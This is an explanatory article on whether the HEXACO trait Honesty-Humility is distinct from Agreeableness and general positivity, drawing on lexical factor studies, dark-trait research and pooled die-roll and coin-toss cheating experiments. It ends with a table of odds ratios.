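# Honesty-Humility as a trait separate from agreeableness and general positivity, in people and in AI systems

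## What Honesty-Humility measures and what general positivity is

Honesty-Humility, one of the six broad traits in the HEXACO model of personality, describes how far a person refrains from deceiving and exploiting other people. Low scorers flatter for favours, cheat when they expect to get away with it, and think they deserve more than others. Psychologists disagree about whether this is a separate trait. Some regard it as part of agreeableness. It could also be a by-product of general positivity, the tendency of some people to describe themselves favourably on every question, including those about honesty. In research on language models, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) built behavioural tests from the trait's four components in *Your LLM, Your Style*.

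### Traits, factors and the six HEXACO dimensions

A personality trait is a fairly stable pattern in how someone feels, thinks and acts in a certain kind of situation. Thielmann, Spadaro and Balliet adopt a probabilistic definition in *Personality and Prosocial Behavior*. A patient person, for example, loses their temper less often than most people, but still loses it sometimes.

Researchers usually measure traits with questionnaires. Respondents rate each statement about themselves from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and their score for a trait is the average of their ratings on its statements. Researchers reverse-score statements that describe the opposite of the trait, so that a 5 counts as a 1.

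Psychologists use factor analysis to decide which statements belong together. People who call themselves talkative also tend to call themselves lively, and factor analysis is a way to find a small number of underlying dimensions, or factors, that would reproduce all such correlations. An item "loads" on a factor to the degree that the two are correlated. Replication Index's *The Structure of Agreeableness* (2020) recounts that Louis Thurstone introduced the method to personality research in 1934, using 60 adjectives and 1,300 raters, and got five factors. The field took several more decades to settle on the five-factor model, or Big Five: Extraversion, Agreeableness, Conscientiousness, Neuroticism and Openness to Experience. Its main rival, the HEXACO model, has six factors, which come from studies of personality words in several languages.

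HEXACO is an acronym of the six traits, with the X from Extraversion. Lee and Ashton describe the high end of each in *The HEXACO Personality Inventory*. People high in Honesty-Humility avoid manipulating others for gain, feel little temptation to break rules, care little for luxury and claim no special status. People high in Emotionality fear physical danger, worry under stress, need support and form strong attachments. Extraverts feel confident in groups and enjoy company. Agreeable people, in the HEXACO sense, forgive wrongs, judge others leniently, compromise and keep their temper. Conscientious people are orderly, disciplined and careful, and people high in Openness to Experience take an interest in art, nature and unusual ideas.

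### The four facets of Honesty-Humility

Each trait divides into four narrower ones, called facets. The facets of Honesty-Humility are Sincerity, Fairness, Greed Avoidance and Modesty. The sample items below come from the 60-item version of the questionnaire, which has ten items for each trait. *The HEXACO–60* (Ashton and Lee, 2009) prints this version in full.

Sincerity is being unwilling to flatter people or pretend to like them to get something ("If I want something from someone, I will laugh at that person's worst jokes", which is reverse-scored, so agreement lowers the score). Fairness is avoiding fraud and corruption ("I would never accept a bribe, even if it were very large"). Greed Avoidance is being uninterested in wealth and in displaying it ("Having a lot of money is not especially important to me"). Modesty is seeing oneself as an ordinary person with no claim to privileges ("I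 think that I am entitled to more respect than the average person is", also reverse-scored).

The Sincerity items matter most for telling honesty apart from niceness. In a sample item on UBC Sauder's *HEXACO Personality Inventory (HEXACO PI)* page, respondents say whether they would act "very nicely" toward a person they dislike in order to get something out of them. Agreeing lowers their Honesty-Humility score, even though a bystander who saw only the behaviour would probably call it friendly.

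The ten items also cover both less and more than the word "honesty" suggests. Four concern money and status, which aren't directly related to telling the truth. The other six concern deceit, theft or bribery for the respondent's own benefit. None covers white lies told to spare a friend's feelings, so a high score is good evidence that someone is unwilling to exploit people, but much weaker evidence that they are habitually blunt and truthful.

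### Two meanings of Agreeableness

HEXACO Agreeableness is patience and forgiveness towards people who have given offence, with anger at the opposite pole. Big Five Agreeableness is broader and less consistently defined. It includes sympathy and helpfulness, but how much honesty and modesty it includes, if any, depends on the questionnaire. In the long NEO inventory, a standard Big Five questionnaire, straightforwardness and modesty are facets of Agreeableness. The Agreeableness scale of the Big Five Inventory, another common questionnaire, barely measures either.

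A shop manager might give way when staff argue with her, forgive a supplier who let her down badly, and never raise her voice. She might also inflate her expense claims and praise the regional director's ideas, which she thinks are poor, because she wants his job. Her HEXACO Agreeableness is high and her Honesty-Humility is low. A manager with the opposite profile might return an overpayment that nobody had noticed and tell the director what she thinks of his plan, but snap at her staff and stop speaking to the supplier. Although only the first manager steals, a Big Five scale that mixes patience with honesty might give both about the same score, near the middle.

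How common such people are depends on how strongly the traits correlate. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and its square is the share of variation that two measures have in common. Ashton and Lee calculated scores on the 60-item version from answers that 936 Canadian students and 734 Oregon adults had given to longer forms of the questionnaire. Honesty-Humility correlated .26 with HEXACO Agreeableness among the students and .25 among the adults, or about 7% and 6% of shared variation. It correlated .41 among the students and .34 among the adults with the Agreeableness scale of the NEO Five-Factor Inventory, a short Big Five questionnaire. The .34 is probably an underestimate, because the Oregon adults had filled in the two questionnaires nine years apart.

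Patient people who cheat and honest people who quarrel should therefore be common. But the correlations are low partly because Ashton and Lee wanted scales that overlapped little and dropped items that loaded noticeably on a second factor. In the long form of the questionnaire, the correlation between Honesty-Humility and HEXACO Agreeableness is higher, at .37.

Sympathy does not fit neatly into any one HEXACO trait. Lee and Ashton report that in the word studies, traits such as soft-heartedness shift between Honesty-Humility, Agreeableness and Emotionality. They measure sympathy with a separate Altruism scale, which does not count toward any of the six trait scores. A warm person therefore does not necessarily score high in HEXACO Agreeableness or Honesty-Humility.

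### General positivity and the general factor of personality

General positivity is the tendency to be described, by oneself or others, as good on every trait. A manager who likes an employee may rate her punctual, creative, calm and honest without much evidence for any of it, and people can rate themselves the same way. Psychologists call this a halo, and it makes scores on unrelated traits rise and fall together. Replication Index's *When Personality Psychologists Are High* (2019) describes a statistical model by Anusic and colleagues that gives the halo its own factor alongside the Big Five, so that researchers can separate it from the traits.

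A related idea is the general factor of personality, a single statistical factor on which the desirable poles of all the broad traits load. Someone who scores high on it appears open-minded, hard-working, sociable, friendly and emotionally stable. The factor typically accounts for 20 to 60% of the variation in the underlying traits, depending on the questionnaire and the sample (Van der Linden, Dunkel and Wu, 2021, *Is there a Meaningful General Factor of Personality?*). Researchers mostly agree that the factor appears in the data, but they disagree about what it is.

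On one reading, the general positivity factor is a real trait, something like social effectiveness or emotional intelligence. A person who understands social situations, and is able and willing to act on that understanding, would tend to be calmer, friendlier and more reliable, and would deserve the higher ratings. Van der Linden and colleagues favour this view. They point out that the factor predicts supervisors' ratings of job performance and objectively measured delinquency, and that people's self-ratings on it overlap with the ratings others give them. They argue that a mere habit of answering positively should not produce either result.

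On the other reading, the factor is evaluative bias, meaning that it captures how good an answer sounds and very little about what the person is like. *The General Factor of Personality and Evaluation* isolated the general factor and found that it grouped words of similar desirability but opposite meaning. "Unambitious" and "workaholic", for example, sat together at the negative end because both are unflattering, though nobody's behaviour fits both. Rewording items so that neither answer sounds better also shrinks the factor. Van der Linden and colleagues accept this, but reply that some of the factor always remains and that neutral wording probably makes the questionnaire somewhat worse at predicting behaviour. They think many desirable-sounding answers reflect desirable conduct.

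Another reason Ashton and Lee reject a general factor is that they think broad traits correlate because some facets belong partly to two traits at once. This explanation would require no factor above the six traits.

### Correlation and incremental validity

Suppose agreeable people cheat less than quarrelsome people. This correlation doesn't show that agreeableness itself matters, because agreeable people might also be more honest, and their honesty might explain the whole difference. Incremental validity is what a trait predicts after accounting for other measured traits.

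An invented example with 200 people shows the difference.

| Group | People | Cheaters | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeable, high Honesty-Humility | 80 | 8 | 10% |
| Agreeable, low Honesty-Humility | 20 | 10 | 50% |
| Quarrelsome, high Honesty-Humility | 20 | 2 | 10% |
| Quarrelsome, low Honesty-Humility | 80 | 40 | 50% |

Of the 100 agreeable people, 18 cheat, compared with 42 of the 100 quarrelsome people. Agreeableness predicts cheating here only because most of the agreeable people are also honest. Among people high in Honesty-Humility, 10% cheat whether or not they are agreeable, and among those low in it, 50% cheat either way.

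Researchers usually do this with regression, which estimates the effect of each predictor while holding the others constant. With two predictors, the standardised weight for Agreeableness is

$$\beta_A = \frac{r_{AC} - r_{HC}\,r_{HA}}{1 - r_{HA}^2}$$

where $r_{AC}$ is the correlation of Agreeableness with cheating, $r_{HC}$ that of Honesty-Humility with cheating, and $r_{HA}$ that between the two traits. In the table these are −.26, −.44 and .60. The product of −.44 and .60 is −.26, so the numerator is zero and Agreeableness has no incremental validity. The weight for Honesty-Humility stays at −.44.

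In *Who lies?*, Heck, Thielmann and colleagues (2018) found the same pattern in real data. They pooled 16 studies, with 5,002 responses, in which people could win money by misreporting a coin toss or die roll. Five of the studies had also measured the Big Five. Big Five Agreeableness predicted less cheating on its own, but it did not improve the prediction beyond Honesty-Humility.

Measurement error, which every scale has, can also produce incremental validity. If a researcher splits one questionnaire scale into two halves, each half will usually add a little to what the other predicts, even though both measure the same trait, because each makes up for some of the other's error. A small gain from adding Honesty-Humility to Agreeableness is therefore weak evidence that they are separate traits. Measurement error is a less likely explanation when both are used as predictors and one keeps its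 whole effect while the other loses all of it, since two equally noisy measures of a single trait should each keep some.

### Three rival accounts

Honesty-Humility could be a distinct trait, a part of Agreeableness, or a product of general positivity. The predictions of these three accounts differ most when researchers choose situations carefully. Thielmann and colleagues argue that a trait can be expressed only in situations that allow it. A chance to exploit someone is a different situation from a chance to respond to what someone has just done.

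If Honesty-Humility is a distinct trait, it should predict what people do when they could take advantage of somebody at no risk, for instance by lying about a die roll that nobody else saw. HEXACO Agreeableness should predict little in that situation, but more when someone has been treated badly and can retaliate. The link between Honesty-Humility and cheating should also remain when researchers hold Agreeableness and general positivity constant.

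If Honesty-Humility is only a part of Agreeableness, patient and forgiving people should also cheat less, and a good broad Agreeableness scale should predict cheating about as well as Honesty-Humility does. In a milder version of this account, honesty belongs to a large Agreeableness factor but varies partly independently of the rest of it. Behaviour alone can hardly refute that version. It can show that researchers must measure honesty separately, and the remaining disagreement is largely about which level of the hierarchy should be called a trait.

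The positivity account's predictions depend on what the general factor is. If the factor is evaluative bias, Honesty-Humility scores reflect how favourably people describe themselves, and they should not predict honest behaviour that no one observes. High scorers might even cheat more, since someone who lies on a questionnaire may also lie about a die roll. If the factor is real social effectiveness, high scorers should cheat less, but so should extraverted, conscientious and emotionally stable people, because the same factor would underlie all these traits.

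Both versions of the positivity account imply that Honesty-Humility rises with the other desirable traits, but Ashton and Lee's figures fit that poorly. In their two samples, Honesty-Humility correlated −.11 and −.09 with Extraversion, and only .18 and .13 with Conscientiousness. These figures are evidence against the positivity account, but they are not conclusive, because the scales come from the same item selection that kept the overlap with Agreeableness low. The accounts can also each be partly true. A single score may reflect some real honesty, some general good nature and some flattery, and a study that measures only Honesty-Humility cannot separate them.

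## Factor-analytic studies of honesty and Agreeableness

Honesty-Humility correlates weakly with the other HEXACO scales, but Ashton and Lee chose the items partly to keep those correlations low. Lexical studies offer better evidence because they take their list of traits from the dictionary rather than from a personality theorist.

### How a lexical study works

Over generations, people coin words for the differences in character they care about, so a language's personality adjectives should be a fair sample of the traits its speakers find important. The sample matters because factor analysis can only find dimensions among the traits that researchers include. Peabody and Goldberg considered the selection of variables by far the most important influence on any factor structure, and designed a set of adjectives to represent the whole range of English trait words.

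Researchers start by collecting adjectives and removing those that few people know or that don't describe character. Goldberg studied 1,710 English adjectives in 1982, and *Personality Trait Descriptors* (2022) includes all of them in its collection of 2,818 terms. Participants rate how well each adjective describes them. Researchers then factor-analyse the correlations between all pairs of adjectives and name each factor after the adjectives that load most strongly on it. If people who call themselves sly also tend to call themselves greedy and boastful, and seldom sincere or modest, all five words will load on one factor, with sly, greedy and boastful at the low end.

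Six broad factors typically account for only about 25% of the variation in single adjectives. Part of the remainder is noise, since even close synonyms correlate at only about .75, but the six factors also leave out most of the detail. In one English data set, it would take about 40 factors to account for 50% of the variation. Ashton and Lee claim that six is the largest number of factors that researchers find repeatedly across different languages, which does not mean that human character has six parts.

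### The sixth factor across languages

The earliest lexical studies, in Dutch, English and German, supported the Big Five. Saucier recounts in *Recurrent Personality Dimensions in Inclusive Lexical Studies* how the results changed once researchers moved beyond the Germanic languages. In 1994, Szirmák and De Raad failed to find the Big Five among Hungarian adjectives, and their results pointed to six factors. Italian and French studies found six similar factors. Many of the data sets that had confirmed the Big Five also yielded these six when researchers extracted one more factor.

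Ashton, Lee, Perugini and colleagues (2004), in *A six-factor structure of personality-descriptive adjectives*, compared results for Dutch, French, German, Hungarian, Italian, Korean and Polish, and found six similar factors in all seven languages. The new factor had words such as honest, sincere and modest at its high end and their opposites at its low end. Extraversion, Conscientiousness and Openness kept most of their Big Five content, but anger and ill temper, which the Big Five places largely under Neuroticism, marked the low end of Agreeableness. HEXACO Agreeableness therefore differs from Big Five Agreeableness in more than the removal of honesty.

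Deciding whether a Korean factor and a Polish factor are the same takes judgment, and Ashton and Lee had an obvious interest in the answer. To check their own judgments, they gave undergraduates descriptions of the six HEXACO factors and the six lists of adjectives from one language, without saying which description matched which list. The students rated how similar each description was to each list. At least 17 students judged each language, and their average ratings were much as Ashton and Lee had expected.

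The first English results were less clear-cut. In a 2004 analysis, Ashton, Lee and Goldberg found an honesty factor made up mainly of words for cunning and pretentiousness, which was narrower than the trait the questionnaire measures. A later English study by Lee and Ashton found a broader factor, with adjectives for all four facets. The six factors do not appear in every language. Some research suggests that only two very broad factors do, and Ashton and Lee do not claim that their six are universal. But no set of seven factors has recurred in more than a couple of languages.

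The trait words are also closer to ordinary honesty than the questionnaire is. Five personality researchers rated 120 Italian adjectives on how well each represented truthfulness and the four facets of Honesty-Humility. They found no adjective that fitted truthfulness without also fitting Sincerity. The questionnaire therefore probably focuses more narrowly on exploitation because of how Ashton and Lee wrote the items.

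### The case for placing honesty inside Agreeableness

Lynam, Crowe, Vize and Miller argued in 2020 that there was little evidence for Honesty-Humility outside Big Five Agreeableness. They used self-ratings from 1,205 people on 104 items. Crowe, Lynam and Miller had drawn these items from 22 measures of Agreeableness and related traits, including HEXACO Agreeableness and Honesty-Humility.

Lynam and colleagues extracted a single factor from the items, then two, then three and so on, and traced how the factors at each step related to those at the step before. This produced a hierarchy with a general Agreeableness factor at the top and narrower factors, including Compassion, Morality and Modesty, at the bottom. According to Replication Index, the researchers stressed that a separate Honesty-Humility factor did not emerge at any level. If honesty and modesty made up a trait of their own, one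 would expect them to split off from kindness together before they split from each other.

Ashton and Lee replied that the choice of items had produced this tree. The 104 items included many good markers of Honesty-Humility but only three about keeping one's temper, which is central to HEXACO Agreeableness. With so few items about patience, the analysis could hardly separate it from honesty. Ashton and Lee also objected that the set had far too many items about compassion, which produced what psychologists call a "bloated specific", a narrow factor that looks broad only because many of its items are nearly the same.

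Critics have made the same complaint about Honesty-Humility. If they were right, its facets should correlate with each other much more strongly than the facets of other traits do. *Psychometric Properties of the HEXACO-100* (Lee and Ashton, 2016) reports that they do not, based on answers from 100,318 people online and 2,868 students. The facets of Honesty-Humility correlated .45 on average in the online sample and .32 among the students. For the other five traits, the averages ranged from .34 to .45 online and from .37 to .41 among the students. The same data also give the critics some support, because Honesty-Humility and Agreeableness were the only pair of the six scales to correlate above .20 in self-reports. This makes the case for combining them stronger than for any other two HEXACO traits.

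Neither side can settle the matter by quoting correlations between scales. Ashton and Lee had found that Honesty-Humility correlated only .26 with a short adjective scale of Big Five Agreeableness. Replication Index's *A Big-5 Model of the Hexaco-100 Items* (2020) objects that a correlation between two scales is not the correlation between the factors behind them. Random error in the answers pulls the observed figure down. The standard correction is

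$$r_{\text{factors}} = \frac{r_{\text{scales}}}{\sqrt{\rho_1\,\rho_2}}$$

where $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$ are the reliabilities of the scales, meaning the share of their variation that is not random error. If both were .75, for example, a correlation of .26 would become .35. The correction does nothing about the items themselves, though, and a different Agreeableness scale would give a different figure.

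Replication Index therefore reanalysed the 104 items with confirmatory factor analysis. Lynam and colleagues had used exploratory factor analysis, which derives the groups of items from the correlations, so a topic with many items can pull a factor towards itself. In confirmatory factor analysis, the researcher specifies in advance which items measure which factor and checks how closely that model reproduces the correlations. Three good items are then enough to represent a factor, which largely addresses the complaint about unequal numbers of items.

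The reanalysis identified nine narrow factors, including all four facets of Honesty-Humility. When the author reduced these nine to two broad factors, the two clearly corresponded to Honesty-Humility and Agreeableness. They correlated .41, which means they shared about 17% of their variance. However, the two groups of facets overlapped. The correlations within each group were all above .38, but so were 6 of the 20 correlations between an honesty facet and an Agreeableness facet. Morality, the counterpart of the Fairness facet, loaded about equally on both broad factors. The two-factor model also fitted poorly. Its RMSEA, an index of misfit, was .092, above the usual limit of .06. A more complicated model reached .031, but the author had adjusted it to these same data, so it needs to be tested on new data.

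The author prefers to place honesty under a broad Agreeableness factor but concedes that the results do not decide between five factors and six. The correlation of .41 may also be too high, because the model could not remove the halo effect from people's self-ratings. Even at .41, the correlation is hard to reconcile with the idea that honesty is just another name for Agreeableness, and it fits the milder version of the Agreeableness account better.

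### Politeness and compassion

Some Big Five researchers accept that Agreeableness has two parts and put honesty in one of them. DeYoung, Quilty and Peterson proposed in 2007 that each of the Big Five divides into two "aspects", which are broader than facets. They took 75 existing scales, ran a separate factor analysis for each of the five traits, and extracted two factors each time. The aspects of Agreeableness are Compassion, which is emotional concern for other people, and Politeness, which is restraint from aggression and from taking advantage of others. The shop manager who flatters her director to get his job has good manners but lacks Politeness in this sense, because she is using him. DeYoung later argued that Politeness can encompass the content of Honesty-Humility.

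If he is right, the two camps disagree mostly about labels, since both separate a trait of not exploiting people from a trait of caring about them. Researchers have tried to compare the two systems by placing both on the interpersonal circumplex, a circle psychologists often use to arrange social behaviour, with one axis from submissive to dominant and the other from cold to warm. *Unifying the aspects of the big five, the interpersonal circumplex, and trait affiliation* tested whether Compassion, Politeness and the two aspects of Extraversion correspond to positions on this circle. Barford, Zhao and Smillie (2015), in *Mapping the interpersonal domain*, fitted both the aspects and the HEXACO traits to it, using data from 206 people. Because the circle has only two dimensions, two traits can sit side by side on it and still differ in some third respect, such as greed.

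Ashton and Lee have instead measured how much each set of scales misses. They calculate how much of the variation in the Big Five scales the HEXACO scales can predict, divide that by how much of the HEXACO variation the Big Five can predict, and multiply by five:

$$k = 5 \times \frac{R^2_{\text{Big Five from HEXACO}}}{R^2_{\text{HEXACO from Big Five}}}$$

If the sixth scale added no information, $k$ would be close to 5, and if it added a whole scale's worth, close to 6. In one sample, $k$ was 5.74 for the Big Five Inventory and 5.69 for the long NEO inventory, whose Agreeableness scale includes honesty and modesty.

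The NEO figure is the more informative of the two because adding honesty to Agreeableness barely helped. Ashton and Lee explain that the NEO scales gain information about Honesty-Humility but lose nearly as much about HEXACO Agreeableness and Emotionality, because a single Agreeableness score has to cover all three. They admit that a random variable would also raise $k$. The figure therefore shows that the five scales leave something out, but other evidence is needed to show that the missing part matters.

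Ashton and Lee ran a similar calculation for DeYoung's aspects, using correlations from *Using the Big Five Aspect Scales to translate between the HEXACO and Big Five personality models* (Ludeke et al., 2019), which pooled data from four samples with 1,586 people. The six HEXACO scales held as much information as 5.85 Big Five scales, and all ten aspects held less than half a scale more. They also report that the Politeness scale captures rather little of Honesty-Humility, although a few of its items are highly relevant.

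These results count against using the existing Politeness scale as a substitute for Honesty-Humility, but much less against DeYoung's idea, because someone could write a better Politeness scale with more items on greed and deceit. Denissen, Soto and colleagues did something similar for the second edition of the Big Five Inventory when they added an Honesty facet to its Agreeableness scale. This implies that the original scale had neglected honesty, but not that honesty is a separate trait, since the new facet still counts towards Agreeableness. Lee, Ashton and de Vries (2022), in *Examining the expanded Agreeableness scale of the BFI-2*, examined how well the longer scale accounts for Honesty-Humility.

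### The dark factor and low Honesty-Humility

Other psychologists study the same area through "dark" traits, chiefly Machiavellianism (a cynical readiness to manipulate people), narcissism and psychopathy, which they call the Dark Triad. People who score high on one of these often score high on the others. *The Dark Core of Personality* (Moshagen, Hilbig and Zettler, 2018) explains this overlap by a single underlying disposition, the dark factor or D, and treats the individual traits as specific forms of it.

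A person high in D pursues their own benefit at others' expense and holds beliefs that justify doing so. Suppose a landlord keeps a deposit he owes a tenant. He may never think about what the money means to her, he may know she needs it and keep it anyway, or he may enjoy her distress. The definition covers all three attitudes, as well as any justification he gives himself, perhaps that tenants always damage the flat and deserve to lose the money.

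The common core of the Dark Triad sounds very much like low Honesty-Humility. In a sample of 677 people, most of them young women, the two overlapped almost perfectly in a model that allowed for measurement error, although some evidence suggested that they related differently to other measures. Paulhus and Klaiber (2020) count the overlap as an advantage of the HEXACO model. They argue that the dark traits have scattered links to the Big Five but come together under the single factor of Honesty-Humility.

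*Theoretical and empirical dissociations between the Dark Factor of Personality and Honesty-Humility* argues instead that the two constructs are distinct. The definitions give some support for this. The Honesty-Humility items cover bribes, flattery, luxury and special treatment, nearly all of which bring the respondent some gain. A man who spends his own money to ruin a former friend, and feels the friend deserved it, fits the definition of D well. He may still answer every question about bribes and luxury honestly and score high on Honesty-Humility, while his grudge lowers his HEXACO Agreeableness score. D therefore seems to be the broader construct, with low Honesty-Humility as its largest part.

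Researchers have also compared D with the general factor from the 104 items that Lynam and colleagues used, looking at self-reported aggression and criminal behaviour. The results appeared to support the view that D and the general factor are equivalent. But this general factor is broader than Agreeableness as most Big Five questionnaires measure it, because the items also cover HEXACO Agreeableness and honesty. Researchers who refer to a broad Agreeableness and those who refer to a dark factor may therefore be describing opposite ends of the same dimension.

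On this account, honesty belongs to a general moral factor, which is roughly how much weight a person gives to other people's interests when these conflict with their own. This factor is very different from general positivity. A shy, anxious and untidy man with no interest in art may be scrupulous with other people's money. He would score low on D, but unfavorably on most of the traits that general positivity should raise. Consistent with this distinction, Honesty-Humility is almost unrelated to Neuroticism in many samples. Its small correlation with Conscientiousness comes mainly from the Fairness facet, while Greed Avoidance and Modesty are usually unrelated to Conscientiousness.

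A moral factor can still partly reflect how favorably people describe themselves. Almost every question about a dark trait has one answer that sounds better, so people who deny everything unpleasant will score low on D and high on Honesty-Humility, whatever they are like. This could account for part of the near-perfect overlap between the two. Whether Honesty-Humility also loads on a general factor of all the desirable traits is a separate question that requires different data.

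### What factor analysis can settle

Part of this dispute has no statistical answer, because the same correlations fit more than one set of factors equally well. Factor analysis approximates the table of correlations, $R$, as

$$R \approx \Lambda\Lambda^{\top} + \Psi$$

where $\Lambda$ contains the loading of every item on every factor and $\Psi$ is what the factors leave unexplained. The factors are like the axes of a graph, and researchers can turn them. If $T$ is any rotation, then $TT^{\top} = I$, and the new loadings $\Lambda T$ reproduce exactly the same correlations:

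$$(\Lambda T)(\Lambda T)^{\top} = \Lambda TT^{\top}\Lambda^{\top} = \Lambda\Lambda^{\top}$$

If patience loads .7 on one factor and zero on another, and sincerity loads zero on the first and .7 on the second, the two traits are uncorrelated. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees makes both traits load about .5 on one new factor, which could be interpreted as general decency, and about .5 with opposite signs on the other. Anyone who looked only at the decency factor would conclude that patience and sincerity belong to one broad trait, although their correlation is still zero.

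Researchers usually choose the rotation that gives each item one high loading and several low ones. That works well when traits form tight clusters with gaps between them, but Ashton and Lee note that personality traits do not cluster this way. They favour their own axes partly for theoretical reasons, because Honesty-Humility then corresponds to not exploiting others and HEXACO Agreeableness to tolerating exploitation by others. They disclose that they earn royalties from non-academic use of their questionnaire. A Big Five researcher can prefer a single altruism axis, which would run between Honesty-Humility, Agreeableness and Emotionality in the same space.

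The choice of items matters as much as the rotation. *Measures Versus Constructs, Construct Sampling Versus Structure, and Big Versus Little Traits* (2020) observes that many objections to the HEXACO model are about the choice of items, and that the Big Five has the same problem. The choice can favour either model. When researchers jointly analysed two older questionnaires by the psychologist Douglas Jackson, neither written to measure the HEXACO traits, the sixth factor centred on a scale of subtle manipulation. Ashton and Lee don't count this as support for their model, since another pair of questionnaires might give another sixth factor. They rely instead on the dictionary, because nobody chose its words to suit a theory. DeYoung has replied that the dictionary may contain too many words for social behaviour, because people use language mainly for social purposes.

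Correlations between facets do not depend on how the factors are rotated. In three samples, the Patience facet correlated only .05, .10 and .11 with Sincerity. These short scales contain a good deal of random error, but correcting the highest correlation for a reliability of .7 raises it only to .16. Knowing how patient someone is therefore tells one very little about whether they flatter people for favours. Factor analysis cannot determine whether patience and sincerity should count as separate traits or as distant parts of one. *Two, Five, Six, Eight (Thousand)* (2020) argues that psychologists should stop arguing about the number of factors and choose whichever model best represents the traits that matter for their question.

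Evidence from outside the questionnaire's own correlations is more useful. For example, Honesty-Humility differs considerably with age, while HEXACO Agreeableness hardly does. People also tend to assume that those close to them resemble them in Honesty-Humility, but hardly assume this about HEXACO Agreeableness. McCrae and Costa, who developed the NEO inventory, found this pattern within their own Agreeableness scale, where spouses assumed much more similarity in straightforwardness and modesty than in compliance. If these facets all reflected only a single trait, assumed similarity should not differ so much between them.

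Predicting behaviour is a harder test. In a meta-analysis by Pletzer and colleagues, the six HEXACO scales together explained 32% of the variation in harmful behaviour at work, compared with 23% for the Big Five. But those figures come from self-reports, so someone who hides their dishonesty on the personality questionnaire can also hide it when asked about stealing from an employer. In *Filling in the missing pieces*, Hilbig, Thielmann and Heck (2025) instead used two behavioural measures of dishonesty with real incentives. They examined Honesty-Humility alongside six versions of Big Five Agreeableness and four dark traits in 1,916 people.

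## Cheating experiments with real money

Cheating tasks measure dishonesty by giving people a chance to lie for money instead of asking them how honest they are. The researchers never learn who lied, but they can estimate how many people did.

### Coin tosses and die rolls

The best-known die-roll task comes from the economists Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi. According to *Cost-free charity facilitates dishonesty in a dice-rolling experiment*, their participants rolled a die in private, reported the number, and won that many units of money, except that a six paid nothing. If everyone is honest, all six numbers should be reported about equally often.

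Personality researchers mostly use a simpler version with a yes-or-no answer. A participant tosses a coin at home, knowing that heads pays €5 and tails pays nothing, and then reports the result. In another variant, she rolls a die and reports whether it showed a four. The researchers pay her based only on her report. A participant who answers "yes" may have been lucky, so her answer doesn't prove that she lied.

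Researchers do know the chance of an honest win, $p$, which is 1/2 for one coin toss and 1/6 for one number on a die. Let $d$ be the probability that a participant is prepared to lie. There are two ways to end up saying "yes". With probability $d$, the participant says it whatever the die shows. With probability $1-d$, she reports truthfully, and then says "yes" only if she wins, which has probability $p$. Adding the two gives

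$$P(\text{yes}) = d + (1-d)\,p$$

and solving for $d$ gives

$$d = \frac{P(\text{yes}) - p}{1 - p}$$

In one of the six experiments in *When the cat's away, some mice will play* (2015), Hilbig and Zettler offered 88 students €5 for rolling a particular number. Forty of them (45.5%) said they had, while luck alone would produce about 15. With $p$ = 1/6, the share of students prepared to lie, $d$, is (.455 − .167)/(1 − .167), or about 35%. That is about 30 students. About five of them would have rolled the right number anyway, so about 25 lied. The other ten or so winners were honest and lucky, and nothing in the data distinguishes them from the liars.

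The formula assumes that no winner denies winning. If some winners say "no" because they fear looking like cheats, the true $d$ is a little higher than the estimate.

### Sixteen studies together

Luck adds so much noise that a single cheating study provides little evidence about personality unless it is very large, and most were small (the median sample was 196 people). Heck and colleagues therefore pooled the raw data from 16 studies that had used a yes-or-no task with real money and the HEXACO questionnaire. They searched for published work and asked for unpublished data from their own and related laboratories. The 5,002 responses came from 4,855 people, 147 of whom played twice. Most participants were members of the public rather than students. The average age was 41, and about half were women.

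The statistical model applies the formula above to each person separately. It lets the probability of dishonesty depend on the person's Honesty-Humility score, $H_i$:

$$\log\frac{d_i}{1-d_i} = \alpha_s + \beta H_i$$

Here $\alpha_s$ allows the level of dishonesty to differ between studies. The odds ratio, $e^{\beta}$, is the factor by which the odds of dishonesty change when Honesty-Humility rises by one standard deviation. An odds ratio of 1 means no relationship, and one below 1 means that higher scorers cheat less.

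Heck and colleagues estimated that 26.1% of people were prepared to lie. The 95% interval, which has a 95% probability of containing the true value if the model is right, ran from 19.2% to 34.4%. It is wide because the studies differed so much. Applying the formula to each study's share of "yes" answers gives about 2% in an unpublished study of 650 people, but 48% in a coin-toss study that paid only 25 cents. The size of the prize does not seem to explain much of this variation, as earlier experiments found about the same share of liars when the prize was much larger.

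Each additional standard deviation of Honesty-Humility roughly halved the odds of dishonesty (odds ratio 0.53, 0.47 to 0.60). The probability of dishonesty fell from 38.1% for people one standard deviation below the mean to 14.8% for those one above it, and from 53.6% at two standard deviations below to 8.5% at two above.

This is a medium to large effect by the usual standards of personality research, but a low score is still a poor basis for accusing anyone. About 62% of people one standard deviation below the mean were unwilling to lie, even though they could have done so without risk.

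Age and sex do not explain the effect. The odds of cheating fell by about 14% for every ten years of age, and older people also tend to score higher in Honesty-Humility. But when Heck and colleagues held age and sex constant, the odds ratio for Honesty-Humility hardly changed, at 0.56. Sex made no difference to cheating.

### How luck hides part of the effect

Many earlier studies used ordinary logistic regression, which predicts who says "yes" rather than who is prepared to lie. These differ because some honest people win and truthfully say "yes". Applying the formula to the pooled estimates for a die roll with $p$ = 1/6 shows how much the difference matters.

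| Honesty-Humility | Prepared to lie | Honest and lucky | Total saying "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation below the mean | 38.1% | 10.3% | 48.4% |
| One standard deviation above the mean | 14.8% | 14.2% | 29.0% |

Luck adds more "yes" answers to the honest group because it contains more people who report what they rolled, and this brings the two totals closer together. The odds of a "yes" are .484/.516 = 0.94 in the first row and .290/.710 = 0.41 in the second, which gives an odds ratio of 0.44 across two standard deviations. An ordinary regression would therefore give an odds ratio of about 0.66 for one standard deviation, the square root of 0.44, when the true figure is 0.53.

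With a coin toss, where half of honest people win, the figure would be about 0.78. Two studies could therefore find the same relationship between personality and lying but appear to disagree, only because one used a die and the other a coin. Heck and colleagues avoided this by giving the model the correct $p$ for every response.

### Agreeableness against Honesty-Humility

The pooled data show whether Agreeableness or any other desirable trait predicts cheating, as the rival accounts of Honesty-Humility imply. The second column of the table below comes from models that included Honesty-Humility and all the other traits from the same questionnaire.

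| Trait | Odds ratio alone | Odds ratio with the other traits |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty-Humility | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| HEXACO Agreeableness | 0.91 | 1.09 |
| HEXACO Conscientiousness | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| HEXACO Extraversion | 1.10 | 1.14 |
| HEXACO Emotionality | 1.02 | 1.04 |
| HEXACO Openness to Experience | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Big Five Agreeableness | 0.75 | 0.97 |
| Big Five Conscientiousness | 0.85 | 0.94 |
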